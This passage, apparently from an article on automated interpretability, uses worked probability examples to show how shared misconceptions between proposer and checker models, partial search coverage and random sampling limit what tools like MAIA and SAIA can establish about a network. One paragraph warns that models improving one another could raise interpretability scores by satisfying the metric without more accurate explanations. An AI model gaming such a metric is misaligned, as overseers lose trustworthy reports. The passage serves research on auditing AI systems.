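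The calculation applies only when a conclusion depends on every claim. If 100 of the 1,000 separate descriptions in a catalogue are wrong, the other 900 remain usable. The errors do more harm when a later step builds on the catalogue, for example by drawing a circuit from its entries.

Checking claims helps a lot. Suppose 90 out of 100 claims are right, and a check removes 80% of the wrong ones and keeps all the right ones. That leaves 90 right claims and 2 wrong ones, so each remaining claim is 97.8% likely to be right. The chance that five of them are all right rises from 59% to 90%.

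### When the checker makes the same mistake

This improvement depends on the check catching errors that the investigator missed. Suppose half of the 10 wrong claims come from a misconception that the checker shares. The checker catches none of those 5 and 4 of the other 5, so 6 wrong claims remain along with the 90 right ones. The chance that five surviving claims are all right is then 72%.

Shared misconceptions are likely when models from one family propose, test and judge the descriptions. A language model that associates sleds with snow may propose "sled" for a unit that responds to snow. It may then write ten test prompts, none of which puts a sled on sand, and a second copy of the model may accept the description based on the results. MAIA's evaluation had some of this overlap, since GPT-4 wrote the prompts that tested GPT-4V's descriptions.

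Errors that occur together can make a perfect report more likely. In the extreme case, the five gull claims are either all right or all wrong, and the chance that all are right is 90%, compared with 59% if the errors were independent. But the chance that all are wrong rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. Such a report is also likely to look consistent, because wrong claims with a shared cause support each other, while independent errors tend to produce contradictions that somebody can notice.

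Using models from different companies reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Claude and GPT-5 had both memorized the IOI circuit, presumably because both were trained on the same publications. Image generators can also share biases if, for example, their training photographs rarely show a sled without snow.

Barez and colleagues recommend repeating descriptions with different models and settings, and sending inconsistent descriptions for review. This catches errors on which the models differ. To catch errors the models share, the researchers propose testing pipelines on units with known answers and on units built to mislead the pipelines. They also want every automated finding to include an estimated error rate.

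They warn of a longer-term version of the same problem. If developers use automated interpretability to improve a model that then interprets other models, mistakes can reinforce themselves from one generation to the next. Scores may keep rising because the models get better at satisfying the metric, even though their explanations get no more accurate.

### When a search finds nothing

An investigation may also report that it found no misleading cue. How reassuring this is depends on how often the search finds a cue that exists. Let $p$ be the probability, before the search, that the classifier relies on one, and let $s$ be the chance that the search would find it. If the search never raises a false alarm, the probability that a cue exists after an empty search is

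$$\frac{p(1-s)}{1-ps}$$

With $p = 0.2$ and $s = 0.8$, an empty search lowers the probability of a misleading cue from 20% to about 5%. If the search covers only 30% of the network, and a cue is equally likely to be anywhere in it, $s$ falls to 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and an empty search lowers the probability only to 16%. Both reports would read "no misleading cue found", but the second would be only weak evidence that there is none.

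Models with planted answers can give an estimate of $s$ if the planted cues resemble the ones that matter. For example, SAIA was tested on five detectors that either of two attributes alone could trigger, and in three of them it found neither attribute. An empty report from SAIA would therefore be weak evidence that a detector has no such alternatives.

Using descriptions to choose what to examine worsens coverage in a way that is hard to measure. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that inspects the 1,000 SAE features with the most suspicious descriptions, finds nothing harmful and declares the model safer. A feature with a harmless description could still contribute to harmful behaviour. Barez and colleagues recommend that investigators report how far they searched, for example that they found no circuit for deception among the 10% of parts and connections with the highest attribution scores.

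A random sample supports a more general conclusion, but it can easily miss rare problems. If an expert examines 300 random features and finds no harmful ones, we can be 95% confident that less than 1% of features are harmful. A dictionary of 49,152 features could still contain almost 500 harmful ones. This estimate also depends on the expert being able to recognise a harmful feature on sight.

Rott Shaham and colleagues accept this limit for MAIA. They write that absence of evidence from MAIA "is not evidence of absence" and that its explanations don't formally verify a system. As the calculation shows, a search that finds nothing can be some evidence of absence, but only if somebody has measured how good the search is.

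The starting question also limits an investigation. Circuit searches usually begin with a task chosen by a person, and researchers have tended to choose tasks that are easy to define. Automating every step would make the search faster, but it would still miss any behaviour that nobody had thought to ask about. Finding such behaviour would require software that identifies a network's tasks by examining the network itself, and that describes how units affect each other as well as what activates them.
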